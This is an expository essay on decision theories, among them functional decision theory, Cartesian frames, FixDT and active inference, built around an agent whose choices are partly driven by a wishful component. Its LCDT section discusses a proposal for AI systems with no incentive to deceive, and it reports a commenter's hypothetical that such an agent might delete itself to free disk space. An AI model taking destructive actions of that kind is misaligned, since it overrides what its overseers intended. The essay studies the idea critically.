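Functional decision theory is one of the logical decision theories mentioned earlier. The agent regards its choice as the output of a mathematical function that takes beliefs and goals and returns an action. It imagines the function returning a different output, along with changes in whatever depends on that output. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of two working calculators on opposite sides of the world that both show 7336 for 6288 + 1048. Imagining a different sum means imagining both displays changing. But if both calculators are pink, imagining one of them green gives no reason to imagine the other changing colour. Similarly, when the agent imagines choosing differently, it also imagines a change in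 any accurate prediction of its choice, but holds fixed anything merely correlated with that choice.

| Theory | What the agent varies | What changes with it | What stays constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential | The news of what it did | Everything correlated with the act | Only what it already knows |
| Causal | The act | The act's effects | The past, including predictions |
| Functional | The output of its decision function | Whatever depends on that output, including accurate predictions | Everything else, including hidden causes |

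All three theories assign a value of −12 to accepting the original project, because acceptance is correlated only with what it causes. The values can differ when a hidden condition influences the choice or when someone has predicted it.

### A lesion and a craving

The smoking lesion problem is set in an imaginary world where smoking does not cause cancer. A hidden lesion causes both cancer and a craving for cigarettes. Smoking is worth 10 to the agent and cancer −100. The lesion has probability 0.8 given that someone smokes and 0.2 given that they abstain. Cancer has probability 0.9 with the lesion and 0.1 without it.

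An evidential agent works out how likely cancer is given each act:

- Smoking: 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74, so smoking is worth 10 − 74 = −64.
- Abstaining: 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26, so abstaining is worth −26.

It therefore abstains. A causal agent assigns a probability p to having the lesion and holds p constant. Smoking is then worth −80p and abstaining −80p − 10, so smoking is better by 10 whatever p is. A functional agent also smokes, because the lesion does not depend on what its decision function returns.

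Most decision theorists think abstaining is a mistake here, since the agent gives up 10 for good news about a condition it cannot change. David Lewis called this managing the news. It resembles wishful thinking, but a wishful thinker has a distorted belief. The evidential agent may have the correct probabilities for its population, and its mistake is to choose an act for what the act would indicate.

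Defenders of evidential theory reply that the agent has overlooked its own craving. Suppose it notices the craving and so assigns the lesion a probability of 0.8. Its choice then gives it no further evidence about the lesion. Cancer has probability 0.74 whether or not it smokes, so smoking is worth −64 and abstaining −74, and the agent smokes. If it finds no craving, the lesion has probability 0.2 whichever it chooses. Smoking is then worth −16 and abstaining −26, provided the agent would still enjoy the cigarette. Philosophers call this reply the tickle defence, after the felt urge that is supposed to indicate the lesion.

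The philosopher Ellery Eells developed a version in the 1980s that does not need a felt urge:

1. The lesion can lead a rational agent to choose smoking only by affecting what the agent believes and wants.
2. The agent knows what it believes and wants.
3. Given those beliefs and desires, the choice itself carries no further information about the lesion.
4. So the lesion is equally likely whether the agent smokes or abstains, and smoking is better by 10.

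Eells later relaxed the second step. An agent that starts out unsure of its desires can learn about them by deliberating. If it notices that it is inclined to smoke, that inclination is already evidence that it has the lesion, so its eventual choice should add little evidence.

### How good does introspection have to be?

One objection is that people often misread their own motives. An agent may not notice a faint craving, or may mistake it for boredom. The craving may also influence the agent in a way it does not think to examine, such as by leading it to spend its evenings with friends who smoke. In these cases, the act can still be evidence of the lesion even after the agent has examined its motives.

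Whether the agent smokes after introspection depends on the gap between s, the probability it then assigns to the lesion given smoking, and a, the probability it assigns given abstaining. Smoking is worth −80s and abstaining −80a − 10, so smoking is better when s − a is below 0.125. Before introspection the gap is 0.6, so attending to the craving has to remove about four-fifths of it for the agent to smoke. If introspection leaves s at 0.82 and a at 0.72, smoking is worth −65.6 and abstaining −67.6, so the agent smokes. If it leaves s at 0.85 and a at 0.65, smoking is worth −68 and abstaining −62, so the agent abstains.

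However, introspection doesn't have to be accurate for the tickle defence to work. The agent's estimate of the probability of the lesion must stop depending on what it does, and a planner can achieve this even if it misreads a component, as long as it makes the same error for every option. Suppose a wishful component makes the agent put the probability at 0.5, when the craving really indicates 0.8. If the agent uses 0.5 for both options, smoking is worth −40 and abstaining −50, so it still smokes, as it would if it used 0.8 for both.

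Another objection is that an agent with the lesion may no longer be running the theory under test. If the lesion moves people's hands to the cigarettes regardless of what they have concluded, their smoking is no evidence of how evidential agents choose. Yudkowsky and Soares make a related point about the statistics. If everyone followed evidential theory and abstained, smoking could not be correlated with the lesion. The correlation must therefore come from people who decide in some other way, so an evidential agent has no good reason to apply it to itself.

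In Yudkowsky and Soares's formal version of the smoking lesion problem, the lesion changes the agent's desires rather than overriding them. It determines which of two sets of values the agent has, one that likes smoking or one that mildly dislikes it. The agent applies the same decision theory with either set, and cannot tell which set it has. An agent using functional decision theory then considers what the smoking-loving version of its decision function should return. That version controls the act only if the agent has the lesion, so if the lesion has probability 0.5, returning "smoke" is better by 0.5 × 10 = 5. Yudkowsky and Soares agree with Eells that ignorance of one's own desires makes the problem contrived, and they advise philosophers to stop using it.

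An agent with a component is in a less contrived position. Its planner may follow a theory faithfully while something else sometimes produces the act. Yudkowsky and Soares describe such a case, though they use it to criticise evidential theory. An agent can take $1 or $100. Very rarely, a cosmic ray strikes its brain and makes it do the opposite of what it decided, and it must then pay $1,000 for a hospital check-up. If an evidential agent is nearly certain that it will take the $1, it treats taking the $100 as a sign that a ray has struck and that it will end up $900 worse off, so it takes the $1. If rays strike once in a million times, it will take the $1 unless it thinks the chance of its deciding on the $100 is at least about nine in a million.

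The agent could avoid this trap by evaluating its decision rather than its act. Taking the $100 may be a sign of a cosmic ray, but deciding to take it is not, so the decision is worth almost exactly $100. The agent would need to give that decision some probability above zero, because it cannot condition on a decision it is certain it will not make.

Self-knowledge does not help in another of their problems. A house may have termites, which would cost the owner $1,000,000. A perfect predictor who knows whether it does sends the owner a letter asking for $1,000 in exactly two cases: the house is free of termites and the owner will pay, or the house has termites and the owner will refuse. An evidential owner who receives the letter pays, because paying is evidence that the house has no termites. Suppose one house in a hundred has termites. Owners who would pay then lose $10,990 on average and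 those who would refuse lose $10,000, because termites are equally common in both groups. Even an owner who knows all their own desires faces this correlation between paying and having a sound house, since it comes from the rule for sending letters. Causal and functional agents refuse to pay.

### A component that grabs the second box

Causal and functional agents disagree about Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969. An opaque box contains either $1,000,000 or nothing, and a transparent box contains $1,000. The agent may take either the opaque box alone or both boxes. A predictor that is right 99 per cent of the time has put the million in the opaque box if and only if it predicted that the agent would take only that box.

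A causal agent treats the contents of the boxes as fixed and takes both, because the second box adds $1,000 whatever is in the first. An evidential agent values taking one box at 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000 and taking two at 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. A functional agent gets the same figures because the predictor has an accurate model of the agent's decision function, so if the function returned something else, the prediction would have been different too. A lesion contains no such model, so a functional agent can take one box here and still smoke in the lesion case.

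Yudkowsky uses a test to show that the two problems differ. If a causal agent can bind itself before the predictor makes its prediction, it will gladly commit to taking one box, because this makes the million much more likely. But if it can bind itself before any cancer develops, it will refuse to commit to abstaining from smoking, because this would take away a pleasure and leave its health unchanged.

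Now give the agent a component that grabs the second box 30 per cent of the time, whatever the planner decides. The predictor runs a complete copy of the agent beforehand, component included, and puts in the million only if the copy takes one box. The planner in the copy reaches the same decision as the planner in the agent. The two components act independently, like separate tosses of the same biased coin. If the planner decides on one box, there are four possibilities:

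| Copy's component | Agent's component | Probability | Agent receives |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Stays still | Stays still | 0.49 | 1,000,000 |
| Stays still | Grabs | 0.21 | 1,001,000 |
| Grabs | Stays still | 0.21 | 0 |
| Grabs | Grabs | 0.09 | 1,000 |

If the planner decides on one box, the agent receives 700,300 on average. If the planner decides on two, the copy takes both, the opaque box is empty and the agent receives 1,000. A functional agent that varies only the planner's decision therefore decides on one box. A causal agent holds the contents of the boxes constant and decides on two. This gains it an average of 0.7 × 1,000 = 700, since it would take the second box anyway the other 30 per cent of the time.

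An evidential agent also calculates values of 700,300 and 1,000 if it considers its decisions. If it considers its acts, it may go wrong as it did with the cosmic ray. Suppose it is almost certain that its planner will decide on one box. Ending up with both boxes would then suggest that the component had grabbed the extra box, not that the planner had decided differently, so the opaque box would still be full with probability 0.7. Taking both boxes would seem to be worth 701,000, and taking one 700,000. This happens only if the agent is more than about 99.96 per cent sure that its planner will decide on one box, but a planner that has thought the problem through might be that sure.

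If the agent varies the component as well, it imagines that it always leaves the second box alone, in which case the copy does too and one box is worth 1,000,000. No decision by the planner can bring this about. The mistake is harmless in the choice between one box and two, because the agent decides on one box anyway, but it becomes expensive when there are other options. If someone offers the agent 800,000 to give up its turn, it should accept, but if it expects a million it will refuse and lose 99,700 on average. It will also see no use for a lock that stops both the copy and the agent from taking the second box, although such a lock is worth up to 299,700 if it is available before the prediction.

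An agent can also hold too much of its decision procedure fixed. If it mistakes its own willingness to take the second box for an effect of the component it cannot control, it will treat an empty opaque box as part of its situation and settle for 1,000, although deciding differently would have given it 700,300 on average.

### Where the decision function ends

Functional decision theory can represent the component because it uses separate variables for the act and the output of the decision function. In the smoking lesion, for example, the lesion determines which of two functions produces the act. But the theory takes the diagram of what depends on what as an input, and its formula doesn't show which diagram is right. Taking one box is worth 700,300 if the diagram puts the component outside the function, and 1,000,000 if it puts the component inside. Yudkowsky and Soares say that working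 out such a diagram from observation may be the largest open problem for their theory.

*On Functional Decision Theory*, a philosopher's published referee report on the theory, raises a similar problem about other people. If the theory had a different output, everyone who follows it would choose differently, not just the agent who is deciding. Suppose someone is certain that having children would make them miserable, but believes that their father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If the theory recommended having no children, they would probably not exist. They value existing, even miserably, so the theory tells them to have children. The referee suggests that agents might instead suppose that they are the kind of agent who chooses a certain option.

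This would keep the father out of the calculation, but it is ambiguous for an agent with a component the planner cannot control. An agent "of the kind that takes one box" could be one whose planner decides on one box, which is worth 700,300, or one that always ends up with one box, which is worth 1,000,000. The planner's decision can ensure only the first.

The referee also asks what it means to suppose that a function has an output it does not have. That is like supposing that a false sum is true, and in ordinary logic everything follows from a contradiction. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that the lack of a satisfactory account of such suppositions is their theory's main drawback compared with causal theory. Levinstein and Soares (2020) defended the theory in a leading philosophy journal, in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, but according to *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, academic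 decision theorists mostly do not take it seriously. Doubts about impossible suppositions don't affect the question about the component, because a causal agent also has to know whether its "act" is the planner's decision or the movement of its hand.

### Many ways to divide the same world

One response is to stop looking for a single boundary. Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild (2021), in *Cartesian Frames*, describe a mathematical framework in which the same world can have many divisions into agent and environment. A Cartesian frame consists of a set A of options for the agent, a set E of possible states of the environment, and a rule that assigns a possible world to each pair. With small sets it is just a table, with the agent's options as rows and the environment's states as columns. Here is a frame for the planner in Newcomb's problem, leaving out the predictor for now:

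| | Component stays still | Component grabs |
|---|---|---|
| Decide on one box | Takes one box | Takes both boxes |
| Decide on two boxes | Takes both boxes | Takes both boxes |

In Garrabrant's *Introduction to Cartesian Frames*, an agent can ensure something if that thing is true in every cell of at least one row, and prevent it if that thing is false in every cell of at least one row. The agent controls whatever it can both ensure and prevent. The planner can ensure that it takes both boxes by deciding to take two. It cannot prevent this, because the component may grab the second box after the planner decides to take one. So in this frame the planner does not control how many boxes it takes.

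In Garrabrant's example, an agent chooses whether to carry an umbrella, but a meteor might strike before the agent is born. Because of the meteor, the agent does not control whether it has an umbrella. If we assume that there will be no meteor, we can delete the column in which it strikes, and the agent has control. We could likewise delete the column in which the component grabs. The planner would then control how many boxes it takes, but only on the assumption that the component does not grab, which is false 30 per cent of the time.

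We can also move the boundary between agent and environment. In a frame for the whole agent, each option combines a decision by the planner with a behaviour of the component. Garrabrant and colleagues define an operation called externalizing, which moves part of an agent's choice into the environment. Externalizing the component's behaviour gives us the planner's frame, and the opposite operation, internalizing, takes us back. Garrabrant and colleagues call the planner a subagent of the whole agent, but they use the word more loosely than this report does. Their subagents need a share of the options but don't need goals or beliefs.

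The framework also has a theorem that an agent cannot both observe and control the same thing. An agent can "observe" something, in the framework's sense, if it can make its choice depend on it in any way it likes. If it could also control that thing, it could adopt the policy of making the thing false whenever it is true, which is contradictory. So if the planner can notice that the component is about to grab the box and can choose its response freely, it does not control the grabbing. The reverse does not follow, since many things are neither observable nor controllable.

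Cartesian frames show exactly what each boundary implies, but they give no way to choose between boundaries. They also don't yet include probabilities, which Garrabrant and colleagues leave for later work. If we put the predictor back in, the planner can guarantee itself at least 1,000 only by deciding to take two boxes, because deciding to take one may leave it with nothing. A planner that considered only guarantees would therefore choose a certain 1,000 over an average of 700,300.

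### Treating every other agent as beyond influence

An agent using LCDT ("lonely" causal decision theory) assumes that its present decision cannot influence other agents' decisions or its own later ones. The forum post *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* proposes this as a way to build AI systems that have no reason to deceive anyone. The agent starts with an ordinary causal model of the world, finds every path from its present decision to one of these other decisions, and cuts the last link in each path. It replaces each cut link with a fixed probability for what the other agent, or its later self, will do. Since the agent does not expect its actions to change what anyone decides, it has nothing to gain by misleading them.

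This is a serious drawback, as the post acknowledges, because an LCDT agent "cannot even ask a human to open a door". The evening before the client's meeting, it would treat its probability of signing as fixed at 0.8, whatever it did. It would see no use in writing itself a stern note, since the note could work only by influencing its later self, or in instructing a colleague to decline, since the colleague is another agent.

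The first step of a plan usually helps only if the agent's later self carries on. An LCDT agent can still take that step when it already expects the later ones, and when the early work contributes to the result without having to change anyone's decision. But it cannot make the later steps more likely by starting. Suppose preparing a task today lowers an agent's utility by 1, and finishing it tomorrow raises it by 10. An ordinary causal agent foresees that it will want to finish, so starting is worth 9. An LCDT agent uses a fixed probability p that its later self will finish, so starting is worth 10p − 1. If p is 0.5, starting is worth 4 and the agent starts. If p is 0.05, starting is worth −0.5 and it does not. One commenter on the post expects the agent's planning ability to be "hugely impaired", to a degree that depends partly on these fixed probabilities.

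The cuts can also leave the agent with strange beliefs about the world. In another commenter's example, an LCDT agent considering burning someone's kite must still expect the owner to fly it as before, even though the kite would no longer exist. Likewise, if the agent with the project shredded the only copy of the contract, it would still expect to sign it with probability 0.8. Commenters disagreed about whether this makes the agent's model incoherent or merely odd. One pointed out that such an agent might delete itself to free some disk space, because it assumes that its later self will produce the same output regardless. A defender of LCDT answered that the agent would do this openly during training, when its designers could correct it. The proposal is mainly for systems that imitate other agents, which do not need to influence anyone.

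LCDT draws the boundary between what is fixed and what the planner can influence in the wrong place for a planner with a component. The planner has no direct control over what it does tomorrow, but it has a good deal of indirect control, and LCDT rules out much of it. The theory's verdicts also depend on which parts of the world the planner labels as agents. If it labels a smoker's craving as a mechanism, it can expect hiding the cigarettes to weaken the craving, but if it labels the craving as an agent, it has to assume that the craving will be just as strong wherever the cigarettes are. The post says that the theory's guarantees no longer hold if the labels are wrong, for instance if a model represents a human being as a collection of parts, none of which counts as an agent.

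### Control as a pattern in the agent's own beliefs

In all these theories, the agent's options have to be specified in advance. Herrmann (2023), in *Naturalizing Decision Theory*, tries to recover them from the agent's own beliefs and desires. Herrmann's agent assigns probabilities to its own acts, so the account has to reject the thesis that deliberation crowds out prediction. On this account, an agent takes itself to control something if its probabilities for the alternatives track how desirable they are. When the agent learns something that makes one alternative more desirable, its probability for that alternative should rise.

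Consider a new project that is worth 30 unless the main supplier is about to fail, in which case it is worth −60. A failure has probability 0.1, so accepting is worth 21 on average and the agent accepts by default. When the supplier is about to fail, there is a 50 per cent chance that the agent hears about it in time. Herrmann's condition for complete control requires two things of each alternative:

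1. There is something the agent might learn that would make this alternative the best. (Learning nothing new also counts, which covers whatever the agent does by default.)
2. If the agent learned it, the alternative would have probability 1.

The agent must also be unable to learn anything that would make an alternative the best without making it certain. An agent without a component meets this condition. It declines if it hears about the supplier and accepts if it hears nothing.

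If the agent also has a component that signs 80 per cent of the time when the planner has decided to decline, the probability of declining after hearing the news is only 0.2, so the agent does not have complete control. Herrmann has a weaker condition for such cases, that learning the relevant fact must make the better alternative more likely than the fact alone does. It is based on Richard Jeffrey's idea that an agent may only be able to try to make something true. Given only that the supplier is about to fail, the probability of declining is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, because half the time the agent doesn't hear the news and so accepts. Given that the agent has heard, the probability is higher, at 0.2, so the agent has partial control over whether it declines. If the component signed every time, both probabilities would be zero and the agent would have no control.

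The comparison with the fact alone separates the agent's influence from other causes. If failing suppliers usually cancelled projects themselves, the agent would often escape a bad project without having done anything, so only the difference made by learning the fact counts as the agent's influence.

Applied to Newcomb's problem, this account puts the planner's decision inside the decision function, because that decision tracks desirability completely. The component's grabbing lies outside, because its probability is 0.3 whatever the planner learns about the boxes. The number of boxes the agent ends up with lies in between, because the planner can raise the probability of taking one box from 0 to 0.7 but no further. Unlike LCDT, the account does not require deciding whether the component is an agent.

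Herrmann leaves open whether tracking is enough for control or only a necessary sign of it. The most general version of the account requires only that the agent expect to be better off when it learns a fact than when the fact is true and the agent doesn't know it. Someone who enjoys knowing things would meet that condition without controlling anything. Replacing ordinary conditional probabilities with causal ones, so that only the agent's influence counts, might fix this, but Herrmann does not develop the idea.

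A wishful component creates a more serious problem. Suppose an agent holds a ticket that is equally likely to pay out on heads or on tails of a fair coin, and it looks at the ticket half the time. Once it knows that it needs heads, its wish multiplies the odds of heads by 1.5, which raises the probability from 0.5 to 0.6. The same happens to tails if it needs tails. Suppose also that the bias affects its probabilities in advance, so that before looking, it already assigns heads probability 0.6 given that it looks and finds a heads ticket. Given only that it holds a heads ticket, it assigns heads probability 0.55, since it looks half the time. By the agent's own probabilities, learning what is on the ticket therefore makes the desirable result more likely, as Herrmann's weaker condition requires. By that test, the agent takes itself to have partial control over the coin.

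Herrmann assumes a rational agent, which would put heads at 0.5 throughout, so the coin would fail the test. A planner with a wishful component cannot assume this, because its probabilities will follow its desires whether or not it has any influence on the outcome. It therefore needs records of what happened after it wanted heads and after it wanted tails. These will show no difference for a coin, but they might for a job interview, where feeling confident can improve the result. FixDT, a theory about choosing between beliefs that would make themselves true, is meant for cases like the interview.

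## When a wishful belief helps to make itself true

The agent's conviction about the project could change what the agent did, but the chance of success stayed at 0.3. If confidence also changes that chance, as it can at a job interview, the evidence supports one probability for a confident agent and another for a doubtful one.

The philosopher Hilary Greaves gives an extreme example. Bob is about to leap across a chasm, and his chance of reaching the other side is equal to his confidence that he will. He would be accurate whether he was 90 per cent confident or 10 per cent confident, so he can't choose between these beliefs by asking which fits the facts better. But he has an excellent reason to prefer being 90 per cent confident, because he would be much more likely to get across.

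### Choosing between accurate beliefs

Demski's *FixDT*, short for fixed-point decision theory, is a proposal for cases like Bob's. In standard theories, an agent starts from a probability distribution. In Bob's case that would leave the result to luck, since an agent that happened to start out doubtful would stay doubtful and probably fall. Demski's agent starts instead from a map f, where f(q) is the probability of success if the agent adopted belief q. If the agent thinks its beliefs don't affect the outcome, f(q) is the same for every q. For the original project, f(q) is always 0.3.

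The agent then settles on a belief that meets two constraints:

1. The epistemic constraint is that f(q) = q. The belief has to be accurate once the agent holds it. Mathematicians call such a q a fixed point of f.
2. The instrumental constraint is that, if f has several fixed points, the agent adopts the one with the highest expected utility.

The original project has only one fixed point, 0.3, so the agent's wishes have no influence on what it believes. But suppose a new project with the same payoffs succeeds if at least two of three partners commit to it. The agent presents the plan, and each partner independently commits with a probability equal to the agent's own confidence, which they can all read from its manner. All three commit with probability q³ and exactly two with probability 3q²(1 − q), so

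f(q) = q³ + 3q²(1 − q) = 3q² − 2q³.

This equals q at three points:

| Belief in success | Actual chance of success | Value of accepting |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0 | −60 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | +20 |
| 1 | 1 | +100 |

An agent that follows FixDT becomes certain of success and accepts. It is not deceiving itself, because all three partners will commit.

Some maps have no fixed point. Demski's example is a statement that is true if the agent gives it a probability below one half and false otherwise, so any probability the agent picks is wrong. Demski excludes such cases by requiring f to be continuous, which allows steep changes but not jumps. A continuous curve that starts at or above the line f(q) = q and ends at or below it must meet the line somewhere. Demski defends the requirement as a limit on how precisely an agent can know itself.

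### A push past the midpoint

FixDT assumes an agent that can find all the fixed points and compare them. A more ordinary agent might start with some belief, work out its chance of success given that belief, adopt that figure as its new belief, and repeat. Where this ends depends on the slope of f, which is 6q(1 − q). The fixed point at 0.5 is unstable because the slope there is 1.5, so any small distance from it grows by about half with each correction. The fixed points at 0 and 1 are stable because the slope there is zero, so small errors almost vanish.

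An agent that starts out believing its chance of success is 0.45 has a true chance of only 0.43. Correcting its belief to 0.43 lowers the true chance to 0.39, and further corrections lower it to 0.34, 0.26, 0.17, 0.08 and 0.02. Each correction is justified when the agent makes it, but the agent ends up declining a project that it could have made certain to succeed.

Suppose a wishful component adds 0.1 to the belief once, at the start. The same corrections then take the belief from 0.55 through 0.57, 0.61, 0.66, 0.74, 0.83 and 0.92 to 0.98. The agent accepts and gains almost 100. Its belief was false at the start but is accurate by the end. If the agent had been cured of its wishful thinking beforehand, it would have missed nearly all of this gain.

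The size and timing of the push matter. If an agent starts with a belief of 0.3, a single push of 0.1 is not enough, but the tilt described earlier, which raises 0.3 to 0.68, is. If the component adds 0.1 after every correction, the agent reaches certainty from any starting point, because a correction never lowers the belief by more than 0.097. A repeated push of 0.05 is too weak for an agent that starts at 0.3. Its belief falls to about 0.06, where the true chance is 0.01, so the belief is biased and the agent gets no benefit from it.

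Confidence can also help without becoming accurate. Suppose the agent's enthusiasm makes its staff work harder, so that f(q) = 0.15 + 0.5q. The only fixed point is 0.3, where accepting is worth −12, so an agent that follows FixDT declines. An agent with a conviction of 0.68 has a true chance of 0.49. It expects to gain 49 from accepting and gains only 18, but FixDT rules out this belief even though the agent does better with it than by declining. If the staff respond to the agent's manner, the agent might get the same benefit by believing the true chance of 0.49 and behaving enthusiastically anyway. If the enthusiasm depends on real conviction, the agent has to choose between an accurate belief and the gain of 18.

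In other cases confidence does harm, as when a student who feels sure of passing an exam studies less. If f(q) = 1 − q, the only accurate belief is 0.5, and a component that raises the belief to 0.6 lowers the chance of passing to 0.4. The planner therefore needs to know roughly how a wishful belief affects the outcome before correcting or encouraging it.

### What the agent's record leaves out

Demski doubts that an agent could learn this from experience, though the argument is a sketch, not a proof. The agent observes only whether a project succeeded given the belief it actually held, not f(q) itself.

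Demski imagines an agent that gives weights to several hypotheses about the map. It adopts a fixed point of their weighted average as its belief, then gives more weight to the hypotheses that were pulling its belief towards what happened. Suppose one hypothesis is the true map for the three partners, and the other falsely implies that the chance of success is always q/2, half of what the agent believes. If the false hypothesis has more than a fifth of the weight, the average has only one fixed point, at 0. If the agent accepts a project with this belief, the project fails. Both hypotheses predicted this, so neither loses weight, and the agent could go on like this for ever while giving the true map nearly 80 per cent of the weight.

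If the false hypothesis has only a tenth of the weight, the agent can settle on 0.94. The true chance of success is then 0.99, but it would be 0.47 under the false hypothesis, so a few successes are enough to discredit that hypothesis. The agent can therefore learn from experience about a stable point it is already close to, but much less about one it never visits.

Unstable points are harder still. If the agent gives the project a 52 per cent chance of success, it succeeds 53 per cent of the time, which favours hypotheses that push the belief further from the midpoint. Demski warns that this could be a serious loss, because the stable points may not be the good ones. One commenter suggested that an agent could find an unstable point by noticing that the beliefs all around it move away. Demski replied that a hypothesis that held the agent exactly at such a point would gain no weight on average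 for doing so, and would eventually run out of weight.

Another commenter was more hopeful about stable points. In their example, an agent watches two systems. One responds to the agent's beliefs and the other is a fair coin, but the agent doesn't know which is which. Over time, only the first system shows a bias towards what the agent believed, so the agent can learn which one it controls.

These limits on learning affect how much the planner should trust its records. An agent that has doubted itself before every meeting with partners will have a long list of failures that it predicted correctly. The list is good evidence of what happens when the agent doubts itself, but it gives almost no evidence of what would happen otherwise.

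To find out, the agent would have to risk accepting a project while confident. If its confidence has no effect, accepting loses 12 on average, as in the original project. If its confidence would ensure success, accepting gains 100. A single trial is worthwhile if the agent thinks the chance that confidence works is above about 11 per cent, because at that point the expected gain (0.107 × 100) roughly equals the expected loss (0.893 × 12). The case for a trial is stronger if similar projects will follow, since the agent can use what it learns.

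### Biasing beliefs towards success

One remedy would be to build a push toward the better outcome into the agent's predictions. Demski discusses a fictional news network whose forecasts of bank runs influence depositors. Each week there are about 5 per cent more runs than the network predicted, and when it honestly raises its forecasts to match, the number of runs goes up again. The executives therefore ask reporters to forecast 10 per cent fewer runs than they expect, hoping to push the numbers down.

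Demski objects that the adjusted figures are no longer probabilities in any useful sense, because nobody is trying to make them match what happens. Demski also objects that viewers may notice the policy and add the 10 per cent back.

The second objection is more damaging for the agent with three partners. If the partners know that its confidence usually runs 0.1 too high, they will read 0.55 as 0.45, and the project will have the same poor chance as before. The first objection applies fully to the agent whose belief stays at 0.68 while its true chance is 0.49, but has less force against a single push followed by honest correction, because the agent's final belief is then as accurate as any other fixed point. Demski also suggests treating the bias as one more hypothesis in the weighted average, which would pull beliefs towards good outcomes as a voter supports a preferred option. A wishful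 component would fit this description well.

The idea of a built-in push comes from active inference, a theory associated with the neuroscientist Karl Friston. On this theory, the brain tries to reduce the gap between the sensations it predicts and those it receives, either by changing the prediction or by acting to bring about the predicted sensations. *Active inference, sensory attenuation and illusions* (Brown, Adams and colleagues, 2013) applies the theory to movement. To raise an arm, the brain predicts the feeling of a rising arm, and reflexes then move the arm until the feeling matches the prediction.

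When the movement begins, this prediction is false, and sensory evidence shows that the arm is still. If the brain gave that evidence its normal weight, it would correct the prediction and the arm would not move. Brown and colleagues propose that the brain briefly gives sensory evidence less weight. They use this to explain why people can hardly tickle themselves, and why people who try to reproduce a force by pressing on their own bodies press too hard. People with schizophrenia match the force more accurately. When Brown and colleagues removed the reduction in weight from their simulation, the illusion that leads people to press too hard disappeared, but the simulated agent began to misjudge what was causing its sensations.

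An arm that never starts to move resembles the agent that corrected itself from 0.45 to zero, because in both cases accepting accurate evidence too early prevents a prediction from coming true. Ignoring evidence is much safer with the arm, however, because a healthy arm nearly always does what the brain predicts.

Fisher and Hohwy (2024), in *The Universal Optimism of the Self-Evidencing Mind*, accept that this makes all thinking wishful in a broad sense. For example, someone who predicts that they will be drinking coffee notices that they aren't, and keeps looking and acting until they have a cup. The prediction can also be unpleasant, as when a person expects doom and looks for confirmation of it. Fisher and Hohwy describe wishful thinking as "bridled by reality", because predicting coffee cannot produce it where there is none.

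They also discuss optimism in the ordinary sense of overestimating the chance of good outcomes. People who overestimate how much diet and exercise will lower their risk of cancer are more likely to eat well and exercise. Their risk may not fall as far as they expected, but it will be lower than if they had done nothing. This is like the project with the hard-working staff, where confidence helps but never becomes accurate. Fisher and Hohwy cite evidence that optimism can also do harm. Optimists had a better immune response under brief stress, but a worse one when the stress lasted more than a week, perhaps because they kept struggling with something they could not overcome.

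Fisher, Whyte and Hohwy (2025), in *An Active Inference Model of the Optimism Bias*, separate the general optimism of active inference from a specific belief that good outcomes are likely. They simulated agents that made 60 choices between a bet that won or lost $4, a bet that won or lost $1, and not playing. Each agent's optimism level was the probability it gave to being in a situation that favours good outcomes. The best performer had a level of 0.7 and soon settled on the larger bet. More optimistic agents did worse. The most pessimistic, at 0.1, lost some early bets, stopped playing and finished with a loss.

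The agents' optimism did not change the odds in this simulation. It helped because the larger bet was a good one and optimists kept making it after a run of losses. Fisher and colleagues note that optimism would not help someone fishing in a polluted river where all the fish have died. They have not yet fitted the model to human data, so the figure of 0.7 applies to their task and should not be read as a recommended level of optimism for people. In the running example, the agent's original project is like the polluted river in that optimism cannot help it, whereas optimism could help the project with three partners. The agent might feel the same conviction about both.

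### Starting from the best case

In FixDT, actions are a special case of beliefs that make themselves true. If an engineer wires a robot's motor to run whenever the robot strongly expects it to run, both "it will run" and "it will not run" are fixed points, and the robot acts by choosing between them. Demski likes this approach because the theory no longer needs a separate list of actions. A person's fingers respond to what the person expects to type, much as troops respond to where their general expects them to go.

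The forum post *phylactery decision theory* connects beliefs to actions differently, by putting an automatic mechanism between the agent's beliefs and its outputs. If the agent gives an output a probability of 0.7, the mechanism produces that output with probability 0.7. As with Bob's leap, every belief about the outputs is then accurate, so something other than accuracy has to determine which one the agent holds. The post gives the agent a prior belief that its outputs will be whatever some standard decision theory, such as evidential theory, would choose. The mechanism then makes this belief true, and the agent's observations confirm it.

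The same design lets an agent discover what it controls. At first, the agent assigns a probability of 1 − ε, where ε is very small, to everything it might control turning out as the standard theory would choose. It divides a probability of roughly ε among the hypotheses that leave out one item, roughly ε² among those that leave out two, and so on. Suppose the agent might control a lamp wired to the mechanism and a coin, and would like the lamp on and the coin to land heads. If ε is 0.01, it starts out 99 per cent sure of getting both. The lamp comes on, but the first time the coin lands tails, the agent drops every hypothesis on which it controls the coin. The most probable remaining hypothesis is that it controls only the lamp.

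This agent is at first more wishful than any of the people discussed so far, since it is almost certain that a fair coin will land as it wants. But it gives up the belief when the evidence contradicts it, whereas in an agent with a wishful component, the conviction about the project comes back before every meeting. Starting with a high expectation of success also avoids the trap that worries Demski. With three willing partners, an agent that expected success from the start would already be at the good fixed point and would see its belief confirmed.

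The post describes the agent as believing in the best possible world until evidence rules it out, then the next best, and so on until it reaches the best self-fulfilling prophecy. One commenter objected that the hypotheses are ranked by how much the agent controls, not by how good the result is, and that the best prophecy might involve less control. The author replied that the agent could rank worlds by value instead, but admitted that this would be fragile. If there were too many wonderful but unattainable worlds, the agent would never finish ruling them out, and its ordinary learning would suffer either way. The post calls the proposal a hack. The agent does not know that its beliefs influence anything, so it could not work out in advance which were worth holding.

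### Willpower as trust in one's own plans

Demski's *Steam* (2022) applies similar ideas to motivation. "Steam" is the force behind a plan, and it grows as someone goes from playing with an idea to working on it full time. In the simplest version, a plan's steam is the agent's own probability that it will carry the plan out. Each time someone resists a biscuit, they gain a little evidence that they are the kind of person who resists biscuits, which makes them more likely to resist the next one.

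Demski imagines an agent that is good at puzzles but believes it is bad at them. It avoids puzzles when it can. When it can't, it gives up early because it expects further effort to be wasted. It would even bet against itself. If it notices this, it becomes more convinced that it is bad at puzzles, and for most purposes it is right. Something similar happens if the agent knows it is good at puzzles but doesn't know that it knows. It then expects its later self to avoid puzzles or give up on them, so it sees little point in starting one. Demski suggests that willpower may be mostly self-trust, which lets a person coordinate with their later selves.

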